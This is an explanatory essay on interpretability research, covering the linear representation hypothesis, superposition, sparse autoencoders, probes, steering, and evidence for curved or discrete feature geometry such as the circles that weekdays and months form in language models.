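# The Geometry and Discreteness of Learned Representations, and What They Mean for Interpretability

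## Activations, features and the assumption of flat space

A neural network computes its output through long lists of numbers, and training determines what those numbers represent. Interpretability research tries to recover their meaning. Most of its methods treat each list as a point in a space of many dimensions. They assume this space is "flat", meaning that each concept is a straight direction and is more strongly present the further a point lies along it. This assumption is now in dispute, because some concepts seem to lie along curves and others seem to be either present or absent.

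### Activations and the residual stream

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each token, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared communication channel. Every component reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Some components, the attention heads, also read from earlier positions, so by the middle of the stack the vector at the word "bank" can reflect a river mentioned three sentences before. After the last layer, the network compares the vector with one stored vector per vocabulary item to produce a probability for each possible next token.

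An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and one position, for one input. Its length, d, is often in the thousands, and reading it one coordinate at a time usually doesn't work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is so for the residual stream. If we change the axes and undo the change in the weights that read the vector, the network computes exactly what it did before, so no set of axes is special. Other parts of a network do have special axes, which are the individual neurons, but these are not much easier to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

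### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, in whatever form. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and provisionally defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the form. Each feature i has a direction aᵢ, and an activation x is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, zᵢ:

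x = Σ zᵢaᵢ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors roughly obey king − man + woman = queen. Elhage and colleagues later gave the hypothesis its current wording. Use of the term then grew quickly, from two new papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The hypothesis requires only the last step, from features to activation, to be linear. Whether a sentence is sarcastic is a very complicated function of its words, and the hypothesis doesn't cover how the network works that out.

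With d = 3, three features can have perpendicular directions: "in French" along (1, 0, 0), "about food" along (0, 1, 0) and "is a question" along (0, 0, 1). A French sentence that briefly mentions food might have strengths 2, 0.5 and 0, which gives x = (2, 0.5, 0). The dot product of x with each feature's direction gives that feature's strength.

If we add a fourth feature, "about law", it has to share the existing three dimensions. Suppose its direction is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which also has length 1. A text about law at strength 3, with none of the other features, produces x = (1, 2, 2). The dot product with the law direction is correctly 3, but the dot products with the other three directions are 1, 2 and 2, so French, food and a question all appear to be present when none of them is. The vector (1, 2, 2) can also be described exactly as either those three features at strengths 1, 2 and 2,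 or the law feature alone at strength 3. Choosing the law feature alone requires the further assumption that few features are present at a time.

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so there is little room for superposition in three dimensions but a great deal in thousands. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in very small networks with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural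 Networks* (2026) gives the example of two perpendicular directions rotated by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the directions remain perpendicular.

Some people state the hypothesis more strongly than others. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset.

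The term "linear" is also ambiguous. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledged that the 2022 definition had combined the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features add and scale like vectors. Olah thought the second idea mattered more. On that reading, even a ring of directions can count as linear, provided each point on the ring keeps its meaning when scaled towards zero.

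*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three existing senses of "linear representation". In the first, pairs such as man/woman and king/queen differ by parallel vectors. In the second, a linear formula can read the concept from an activation. In the third, adding a vector can change the concept in the output. The paper proves that the three are connected for two-valued concepts at the model's output, provided that angles are measured so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. This measure need not be the ordinary Euclidean one.

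### Five tools, and where each assumes flatness

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** produces most of the pictures in this literature. A researcher collects activations, subtracts their mean, finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud spreads most, and plots the points against the first two or three. Often the points are centroids, each the average over many inputs that share one value of a concept, such as all prompts about Monday. PCA assumes Euclidean space when it ranks directions by spread, because it measures spread as variance in ordinary distance. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this ranking can change if the space is stretched. The directions left out of the plot can't safely be ignored either. According to the same Anthropic note, what looks like noise behind a clean plot may be essential to the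 distances between the points.

A **probe** is a simple model trained to read a property from activations, usually by a weighted sum w·x + b and a threshold. Using a weighted sum builds in the straight-line assumption, because it makes the boundary between "yes" and "no" a flat sheet. A probe's success can depend on how the researcher frames the property. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes scored 62–75% when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, moves on from probes to interventions because probes often find features with no causal role.

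**Patching** is one such intervention. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces part of an activation in one run with its value from the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Swapping a whole activation assumes nothing about geometry. Swapping only the part that belongs to one concept does, at the cut. A common formula is

x_new = x_base − P x_base + P x_source

where P projects at right angles onto a chosen subspace. In the three-feature example, patching "in French" from an English question, (0, 0, 1), into the French sentence about food, (2, 0.5, 0), gives (0, 0.5, 0): the French goes and the food stays. The formula takes for granted that the concept fills a flat subspace and that everything worth preserving lies perpendicular to it.

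**Steering** means changing an activation while the network runs in order to change its output. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) treats it as much the same operation as patching, used for control instead of analysis. The standard method takes the average activation over inputs with some property, subtracts the average over inputs without it, and adds a multiple of the difference v to new activations, so x becomes x + αv. This moves every activation along a straight line in the same direction, and the factor α treats the property as a matter of degree. Activations in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, so the same α can make a large change relative to the activation in an early layer and a small one in a later layer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and suspected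 that they fail where a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour.

**A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** tries to recover the directions and strengths in the formula for x without any labels. In Bricken and colleagues' version, an encoder computes the strengths, z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, an atom, and the full set of atoms is the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

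‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many atoms at once, and λ sets their relative weight. Later versions often replace the right-hand penalty with a cap on the number of non-zero strengths. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

All three parts of the flat picture are built into an SAE. The decoder can only add vectors that lie along straight rays, the reconstruction term measures error in Euclidean distance, and strength is graded because zᵢ can take any value from zero upwards. These choices are optional. For example, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained a variant whose strengths can only be 0 or 1 in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*.

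### Shape, distance and the underlying variable

Disputes over whether representations are curved or discrete tend to conflate three questions. The first is what shape the set of activations has, such as a line, a ring or a few clumps. The second is which measure of distance between activations is relevant to the network's computation. The third is what kind of latent variable, or unobserved quantity, lies behind the activations. It could be continuous like temperature, binary, or many-valued like the day of the week.

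Euclidean distance may be the wrong way to measure how far apart activations are. A language model's output probabilities depend on its final activation only through dot products with the stored token vectors. By Park and colleagues' argument, multiplying the first coordinate of every final activation by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every token vector by ten would leave every probability unchanged, even though it would stretch a circle of activations into a long ellipse. Training on those probabilities therefore cannot single out Euclidean distance as the right measure.

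This argument concerns the output step. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the geometry is less arbitrary inside the network, where components add their results to the residual stream and a normalising step rescales each vector by its Euclidean length, so both the zero point and length matter. Euclidean distance is therefore a sensible first guess for the residual stream, but a worse one for the vectors that attention heads compare with each other. Yao and colleagues show that plain dot-product attention is unchanged by any invertible change of coordinates, provided both sides of the comparison change to match.

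One can also measure distance by effect, counting two activations as close if they have similar effects on later layers. The two measures differ in practice. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions with the largest downstream effect and then steered with them. The median improvement in steering over ordinary probes ranged from 17% for a Llama model to 118% for a Gemma model, and the restricted probes detected their concepts nearly as well. Ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on directions that predict a concept but barely affect the output. The choice of measure also determines the geodesic, the shortest path between two points under a given distance or along a given surface. On a ring, the geodesic along the surface runs around the rim, not through the middle.

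The answers to the three questions can vary independently, as a small example shows. Suppose the days of the week are represented by seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 in a flat plane. No single direction puts the days in order, but two perpendicular directions are enough to locate them all. The arrangement is therefore circular, while the space around it is flat.

The distances between the same seven points depend on how a network uses the activation. If it reads the angle and passes it on, a 10-degree shift always makes the same difference, and Monday is further from Thursday than from Tuesday (2.69 against 0.90 along the circle). If it instead passes on only which of the seven points is nearest, moving 10 degrees away from Monday's point has no effect, moving from 20 to 30 degrees away changes the day, and Monday is exactly as far from Thursday as from Tuesday.

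The same ring can also represent different variables. If inputs are only about whole days, the variable has seven values. If they also mention hours, and "midnight on Tuesday" lands between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the variable is continuous (the example is Olah's). A plot of the seven daily centroids would look the same in both cases. A seven-valued variable also doesn't need a ring, since seven perpendicular directions, one per day, would store it just as well.

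### Three positions

One view takes the formula for x literally and holds that an activation is a sum of a few directions, each scaled by its strength, from a very large fixed set. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) call the features in this set atomic and hold that larger SAEs recover more of them.

On the view that concepts lie on curved manifolds, an activation is still a sum, but each concept contributes a point from its own low-dimensional, possibly curved set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats the linear hypothesis as the special case in which every set is a straight ray.

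If representations are binary or discrete, a feature is either present or absent, or a variable is in one of a finite number of states, with nothing meaningful in between. On this view, the residual stream divides into activation plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect on later layers. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) calls them stable regions. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) likewise describes the circle that weekdays form in real models as seven separate spokes.

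## The case for sparse sums of directions

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues is the most developed form of the first position. They postulate that x = Σ zᵢaᵢ, derive what must follow if it holds, and look for those consequences in real models.

### The postulate

In their notation x is the input text and f(x) is the activation it produces. The postulate is

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of the matrix A are the feature directions, each of length 1, and z(x) lists the strengths of all M features for the text x. Since M is far larger than the dimension d, the equation alone rules out almost no representations, so the theory depends on the conditions it places on z and A.

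At most K of the strengths are non-zero for any one text, so z is "K-sparse". A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon might involve tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a decisive victory, but none of the many thousands of other features. Strengths are also never negative. A text can be about cats to some degree or not at all, and opposites such as hot and cold need separate features.

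The condition on A is a "lower restricted isometry" condition. For some fixed γ above zero,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries

The condition uses 2K because we want to compare two texts. If each text has a K-sparse list of strengths, the difference between the lists has at most 2K non-zero entries, and the condition ensures that the distance between the two activations is at least γ times the size of that difference. Two different K-sparse lists can therefore never produce the same activation. The earlier example of four features in three dimensions breaks the condition once K reaches 2, because A sends the four-entry list (1, 2, 2, −3) to zero. In thousands of dimensions, randomly chosen directions satisfy the condition with high probability.

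### Reading features with dot products

The condition guarantees that an activation determines its strengths, but not that a later layer can read them easily. In an earlier paper, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the same three researchers (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separated these two claims as linear representation (the formula itself) and linear accessibility (a dot product with some probe vector bᵢ recovers each strength, up to an error ε).

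The error comes from interference. The probe for feature i also responds to every other active feature j, in proportion to their overlap, the dot product of bᵢ and aⱼ. If k features are active with strengths of at most 1, and every overlap is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping the overlaps among m features below ε/k takes roughly (k/ε)² log m dimensions. Because this grows only logarithmically with m, the number of features can still be exponential in the dimension, but reading them with dot products requires the factor of k². Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions and probes does much better, whereas a non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Adding a threshold to the probe barely reduces the number of dimensions needed.

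These bounds cover the worst combination of active features. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) finds that when the directions are random, about k log m dimensions are enough for a given combination with high probability, because interference from different features mostly cancels. With a million features, ten of them active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the worst-case construction needs about 26,000 dimensions, while Vompa's bound, ignoring noise, needs about 1,500. Residual streams with a few thousand dimensions could meet the second requirement but not the first. Real directions aren't random, however, and features that often occur together may well overlap more than they would by chance.

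Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's direction and its best probe can differ. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −1) still reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. Likewise, (0, 1) reads "happy" perfectly. Both probes work because each is perpendicular to the *other* feature's direction. Adding more "cat" to an activation therefore means adding (1, 0), even though the probe that detects it is (1, −1).

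### Why the dictionary should be unique

Peng and colleagues' first theorem limits how a different dictionary could describe the same activations. It assumes that the postulate holds and that the strengths are "rich", meaning that for every set of K features there are texts in which those strengths vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that also reproduces every activation exactly and satisfies the same kind of isometry condition must use at least K directions for at least one text. If it has the same size and the same description length as the original, it is the original dictionary in another order. If it has fewer directions than the original, it must use at least 2K of them for at least one text.

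Peng and colleagues explain the pressure behind this with an analogy. A person sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves space in the dictionary and shortens the daily description. One day the person sees a tree with no sidewalk, and can only describe it by inventing "nosidewalk" and using both words together. The vocabulary is now as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description of a lone tree is longer. Once the world contains enough combinations, using separate words takes less total space for the dictionary and the descriptions.

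This conclusion may seem too strong because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different atoms, and a broad atom in a small SAE often "splits" into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers could take their theorem as a reason to reject the hypothesis.

Their answer is the recovery principle. Nobody knows M, and any SAE is probably too small. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active in a random text, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all features except the m most common. The second theorem considers a dictionary of size m whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary contains a near-copy of every feature for which

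pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, the tail T(m) shrinks and rarer features pass the threshold. A small SAE should thus contain the commonest true features, along with some mixtures that larger SAEs will separate.

The guarantee covers relatively few features. If prevalence falls with the square of a feature's rank, the guaranteed number of features grows only as the square root of m, so an SAE four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. In simulations with known features, SAEs recovered a much larger share than this. The guarantee also requires that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, that the strengths of the active features spread over all combinations of values, and that the SAE uses the right K. Features such as "potatoes", which never occur without "food", violate the first condition, but a third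 theorem extends the result to such parent and child features. The proofs are machine-checked, so any doubt is about whether real networks meet the assumptions.

### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle's three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for use in search. The models were Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on about 90 million text vectors. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and allowed each atom only one match.

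The theory predicts that many atoms of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, whereas few should if the SAE were only cutting the data into finer pieces. Of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs, 72.6% (Gemini) and 69.4% (Nemotron) had a match at all five larger sizes. The share falls at larger sizes, to 48.5% and 38.9% for SAEs of 32,768 atoms. When the researchers retrained the Gemini SAEs from a different random start, 87% of atoms matched at 4,096 but only 54.5% at 32,768, so nearly half of a fairly large dictionary can depend on the random seed. The theory allows for these declines because the additional atoms should be rarer and less secure, and more common atoms were indeed more likely to persist.

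SAEs trained on different datasets should also share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of 16,384 atoms on five collections of text, including a pair that split Wikipedia-based datasets from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across collections. The match rate for PCA directions was mostly 0% and never above 15%. PCA is a weak baseline here, since directions with nearly equal spread can rotate freely when the data change slightly, but the comparison shows that similar data don't automatically produce matching directions.

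The most surprising prediction about splitting is that a parent feature that disappears as the SAE grows should return once the SAE is large enough. Suppose the true features are "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one atom does best by learning mostly "pet" with a little of the other two. With two atoms, it does better by learning "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no atom responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn a separate atom for each feature.

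Peng and colleagues looked for this pattern in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and species within their taxonomic groups. They measured how well the best single atom recovered each category on held-out examples. Average recovery at every level of all three hierarchies was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. Words beginning with "a" showed the dip and return. In the SAE with 512 atoms, one atom responded to 96% of words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". The corresponding shares were 24% and 34% at 2,048 atoms, because other atoms covered those groups, and 95% and 93% at 131,072. The dip vanished when they let the smaller SAEs use as many atoms per text as the largest ones, so the usual splitting may come from too tight a limit on active atoms as much as from dictionary size.

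Other work is less favourable to the idea that SAE atoms are the smallest units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports findings by Leask and colleagues that many atoms are approximately sparse mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones, and that fragmentation often continues as dictionaries grow. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE with an added penalty on atoms that other atoms can rebuild. Some ordinary atoms then split several ways, but reconstruction error is 9.3% larger. A defender of the atomic theory can reply that the old atoms were mixtures because the SAE was too small or too restricted. That reply is reasonable, but it can be made about almost any unstable atom, and nobody has an independent way to tell when an SAE is large enough.

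The three tests also don't prove the postulate itself. They confirm its predictions, but other structures in the data could make SAEs agree, especially since every SAE in the comparison assumes straight directions and sparse strengths. Agreement between models offers some further support, but only about 11,000 of the 131,072 atoms in the largest Gemini SAE (about 8%) had a counterpart in the Nemotron SAE whose strengths correlated at 0.7 or above. None of these comparisons involves changing an activation and observing the result, so a stable atom may reflect a regularity in the texts that the network preserves but never uses. Embedding models also differ from chat models, which must keep information in the residual stream for predicting later words. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

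### Evidence from language models

For language models, the evidence that directions are often enough is more practical. Garg and colleagues cite linear probes that read sentiment and the state of a board game, experiments that steer models along fixed directions, and SAE features that researchers have used to explain how a model plans a poem or answers a simple question. These results support the weak version of the linear hypothesis for many concepts. Steering is stronger evidence than matching atoms because it changes what the model does.

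Mackey and colleagues tried to measure how much of an activation is linear without first choosing a concept. If a feature is a ray from the origin, making it slightly stronger moves the activation in the direction of the ray. If a feature is a circle around the origin, a small move along the circle is at right angles to the radius. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can vary locally therefore keeps the straight features and removes the circular ones.

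They first tried this on a small network that both added numbers modulo 53, using circles, and rebuilt a list of sparse features. When they kept only the local directions, the network could still rebuild the features, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. Removing those directions instead preserved the addition and badly damaged the rebuilding.

They then applied the projection to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and used a tool called the J-lens to translate the projected activations into likely words. For Qwen-2.5, the linear part alone gave better readings than the full activation on five of six sets of tasks, and equally good ones on poetry. For OLMo-2 and LLaMA-3.2, the linear part also gave better readings on multilingual text, typing errors and word associations. On arithmetic, however, the perpendicular part gave better readings than the full activation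 for OLMo, and removing either part made the readings worse for LLaMA.

This is good evidence that most of the content that the J-lens can read in these models behaves like a sum of rays. However, the J-lens is a linear map, so it may be poor at translating whatever a network stores in a curve. Mackey and colleagues describe the projection as a heuristic, because a curved set that isn't a circle or sphere around the origin can be partly counted as linear.

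### How straight features can trace a curve

Proponents of the flat view still have to explain why dates and colours appear as rings. Peng and colleagues argue that a few straight features will produce a ring, without any curved feature, if their strengths vary together in the right way.

Take three features, "red", "green" and "blue", with perpendicular directions. For a colour at angle θ on the colour wheel, let their strengths be

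z = (1 + cos θ, 1 + cos(θ − 120°), 1 + cos(θ − 240°))

None of these strengths is ever negative. Red, at 0°, has strengths (2, 0.5, 0.5). Yellow, at 60°, has (1.5, 1.5, 0), and green, at 120°, has (0.5, 2, 0.5). A straight path from red to green would have its midpoint at (1.25, 1.25, 0.5), but yellow lies further out, so the path is an arc. Every colour on the wheel is the same distance, about 1.22, from the point (1, 1, 1), and its strengths always add up to 3, which keeps all the points in one plane. The colours therefore form a circle, even though each feature is still a straight direction and each activation is still a weighted sum of those directions.

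To show that this can happen in a real model, Peng and colleagues had to rule out similarity between the feature directions as another possible source of curvature. They discarded the directions and ran PCA on the strengths alone. For the 366 dates of a leap year, the strengths of just 12 month-related features reproduced the curved arrangement that PCA finds in the full 3,072-dimensional embeddings. Eight features did the same for 374 strong, bright colours. Peng and colleagues chose both sets of features, and the range of colours, by looking through the data, so the result shows that a suitable small set of features exists, but not that an SAE would identify it unaided.

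The dates also show that a ring in a PCA plot is weak evidence about the shape of a representation. A model could represent the twelve months with perpendicular features, where each fades as the next rises, with strengths cos s and sin s as s goes from 0° to 90°, and December fades into January. The path through the year would then turn in a new direction every month. The first two principal components would still show a closed ring, with a bulge between each pair of adjacent months, but they would contain only about 30% of the variance.

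Mackey and colleagues describe the same mechanism but classify the resulting hoop as a multidimensional part of the activation rather than a linear one. Both descriptions fit the mathematics. In the colour example, a single number, θ, fixes all three strengths. If the strengths never vary in any other way, it is simpler to say that the network represents an angle. Three separate features are the better description if "red" also occurs alone, or in proportions that no point on the wheel has. Peng and colleagues have some evidence of this, since their eight colour features also respond to colour words in several languages and to paintings, which the SAE never saw in training. But this evidence consists of only the five strongest examples of each kind for each feature, so it doesn't show how freely the strengths vary.

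The recovery principle assumes that the strengths of active features spread over all combinations of values, but strengths that trace a ring are limited to certain combinations. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the true features when they are needed to explain a curve under the flat view. An SAE trained on a genuinely curved feature may also cover it with atoms that each respond to one stretch of the curve, so we would expect twelve month-like atoms under either view.

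## The case for curved manifolds

Proponents of the manifold view think that a ring of month-like atoms often comes from a single curved feature. They think the network stores one variable, the time of year, as a position on a curve. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers wrote much of the recent work, claims more generally in its series of posts *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) that curves in activation space mirror the structure of concepts. For example, weekdays form circles, and colours form a surface of hue, saturation and lightness.

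### Adding points instead of directions

Bhalla and colleagues formalise the view as an "additive mixture of manifolds". The network has many manifolds, each a low-dimensional set of points. Only a few of them, the set S, are active for any one input, and the activation is

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the manifolds i in S

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ is the map that places the manifold in activation space. An activation therefore depends on which manifolds are active and the position on each one.

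Suppose that the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 in the first two of three dimensions, with Monday at 0° and Tuesday at 51.4°, and that "in French" is a ray along the third. An English sentence about Tuesday then has the representation (0.62, 0.78, 0), and a French one, with "in French" at strength 2, has (0.62, 0.78, 2).

If every manifold is a ray, only the strength zᵢ can vary along manifold i, so fᵢ(mᵢ) is zᵢaᵢ and the sum reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition also applies to curved manifolds. Each manifold fits inside a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions (two for the weekday circle), and superposition begins when the kᵢ add up to more than d.

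The circle in this example has no way to represent strength, so it can't represent a text as slightly about Tuesday. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) avoids this problem by giving every feature a magnitude, which turns the circle into a cone with its tip at the origin. This is close to Olah's condition that each point on a ring should keep its meaning when scaled towards zero.

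Bhalla and colleagues use their formula as a setting in which they can prove things about SAEs, and don't claim that real networks obey it. They use "manifold" in practice to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie, and admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In mathematics, a manifold must look flat close up at every point, and seven weekday centroids are too few to show that a structure does. Bhalla and colleagues plot several of these structures for Llama 3.1 8B, including ones for ages, temperatures and colours. In the colour plot, hue runs around a bowl-shaped surface.

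### When two dimensions make one feature

A defender of straight features can describe any circle by two perpendicular coordinates and call each coordinate a feature. The manifold view therefore needs a criterion for when this is a mistake. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed one based on statistics. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that its coordinates split into two groups, a and b, in one of two ways:

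- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a mixture of two populations that don't overlap, and one of them has b fixed at zero, so that it needs fewer dimensions.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent features or into a mixture of features that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of place names might be independent, which would make them two features. A representation of dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed is a mixture, since no two breeds are present together.

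A circle fails both conditions. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and rotating the axes doesn't help because rotation leaves the circle unchanged. The circle isn't a mixture either, because any straight line crosses it at two points at most, which is a negligible share of the data.

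Under a literal reading of the definition, seven exact points on a circle, one for each weekday, are a mixture and therefore reducible, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the data. A continuous circle is still irreducible. Engels and colleagues replace the strict definition with two scores. The first is the least mutual information between the coordinates over all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. They acknowledge that both scores are matters of degree. Neither score involves changing an activation and measuring the effect.

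### Finding the weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues found their circles with SAEs, even though SAEs represent features as straight directions. An SAE with only two atoms for the weekday plane would need both for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE does better with many atoms that point to different places around the circle, so that one or two are enough for any given day. Neighbouring atoms have high cosine similarity, so they can be found as a group.

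The researchers first group atoms by cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuild the activations using only that group's atoms, which removes the effect of everything else in the text. They then run PCA on the rebuilt activations and compute the two scores.

They applied this to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and to three layers of Mistral 7B. Weekdays and months each appeared in order around a circle in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles were usually in the second and third principal components because the first measured intensity, so the overall shape was closer to a cone, as expected under Gurnee and colleagues' convention.

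The groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on the combined scores. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the scores mainly confirmed the discovery. They were puzzled to find so few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. They suggest that the grouping may be too crude, that most such features may have more than two dimensions, or that there may not be many. Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, call manifolds "ubiquitous", but they chose the concepts they studied because those concepts vary continuously.

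### Changing the day

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles. They gave models 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have them and still be unable to do this arithmetic.

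To intervene, they took the activation at the word "Monday" and kept its five largest principal components. They fitted a linear map from these components to a unit circle on which each day has an assigned angle. They then moved the activation to the point for another day, such as Thursday, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle, it should now answer as if the question had been about Thursday.

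In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this intervention changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday question. It usually worked better than replacing just the five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component version left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part may still have contained information about Monday. The comparison with whole-activation patching is better evidence, and it shows that two dimensions contain nearly everything about the day that these models need for the task.

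The researchers also fitted a circle in the plane identified by the SAE atoms in Mistral's layer 8. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a lower number means a more successful change. At layer 8, the SAE plane reached −2.01 and the plane fitted directly to the questions reached −2.58. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still reached −2.32, while the other had no effect (0.03). The SAE plane was the more robust of the two, even though its atoms came from ordinary text and not from calendar questions.

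In a final test, they moved the activation to points all over the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Engels and colleagues conclude that the day is encoded as an angle in a two-dimensional representation. Seven separate spokes would produce a similar picture, however, because each point in the plane would match the nearest spoke best, whatever its distance from the centre. The experiment supports the plane as a unit more strongly than it supports the circle within it. (Engels and colleagues also tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" to see whether the circle is continuous.)

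### A curved sheet for mean and spread

Weekdays have only seven values, so they are a poor test of continuity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied two quantities that can vary smoothly, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from such a distribution with known μ and σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The researchers call the model's predicted distribution its belief.

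They collected activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. In one set of lists, they held σ at 100 and varied μ from 300 to 700. In another, they held μ at 500 and varied σ from 20 to 200. PCA at layer 14 showed two smooth, strongly curved paths, roughly perpendicular to each other. Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in models from the OLMo and LFM families.

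Linear probes could still distinguish nine values of the mean μ, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Linear probes can therefore be accurate even when the representation is curved, but different stretches of the curve need different probes.

Sarfati and colleagues next switched the distribution partway through a list of numbers. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 throughout. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to 700, but its predicted standard deviation rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. Meanwhile, the activations moved from the region for a mean of 300 through a region of high uncertainty and settled in the region for a mean of 700.

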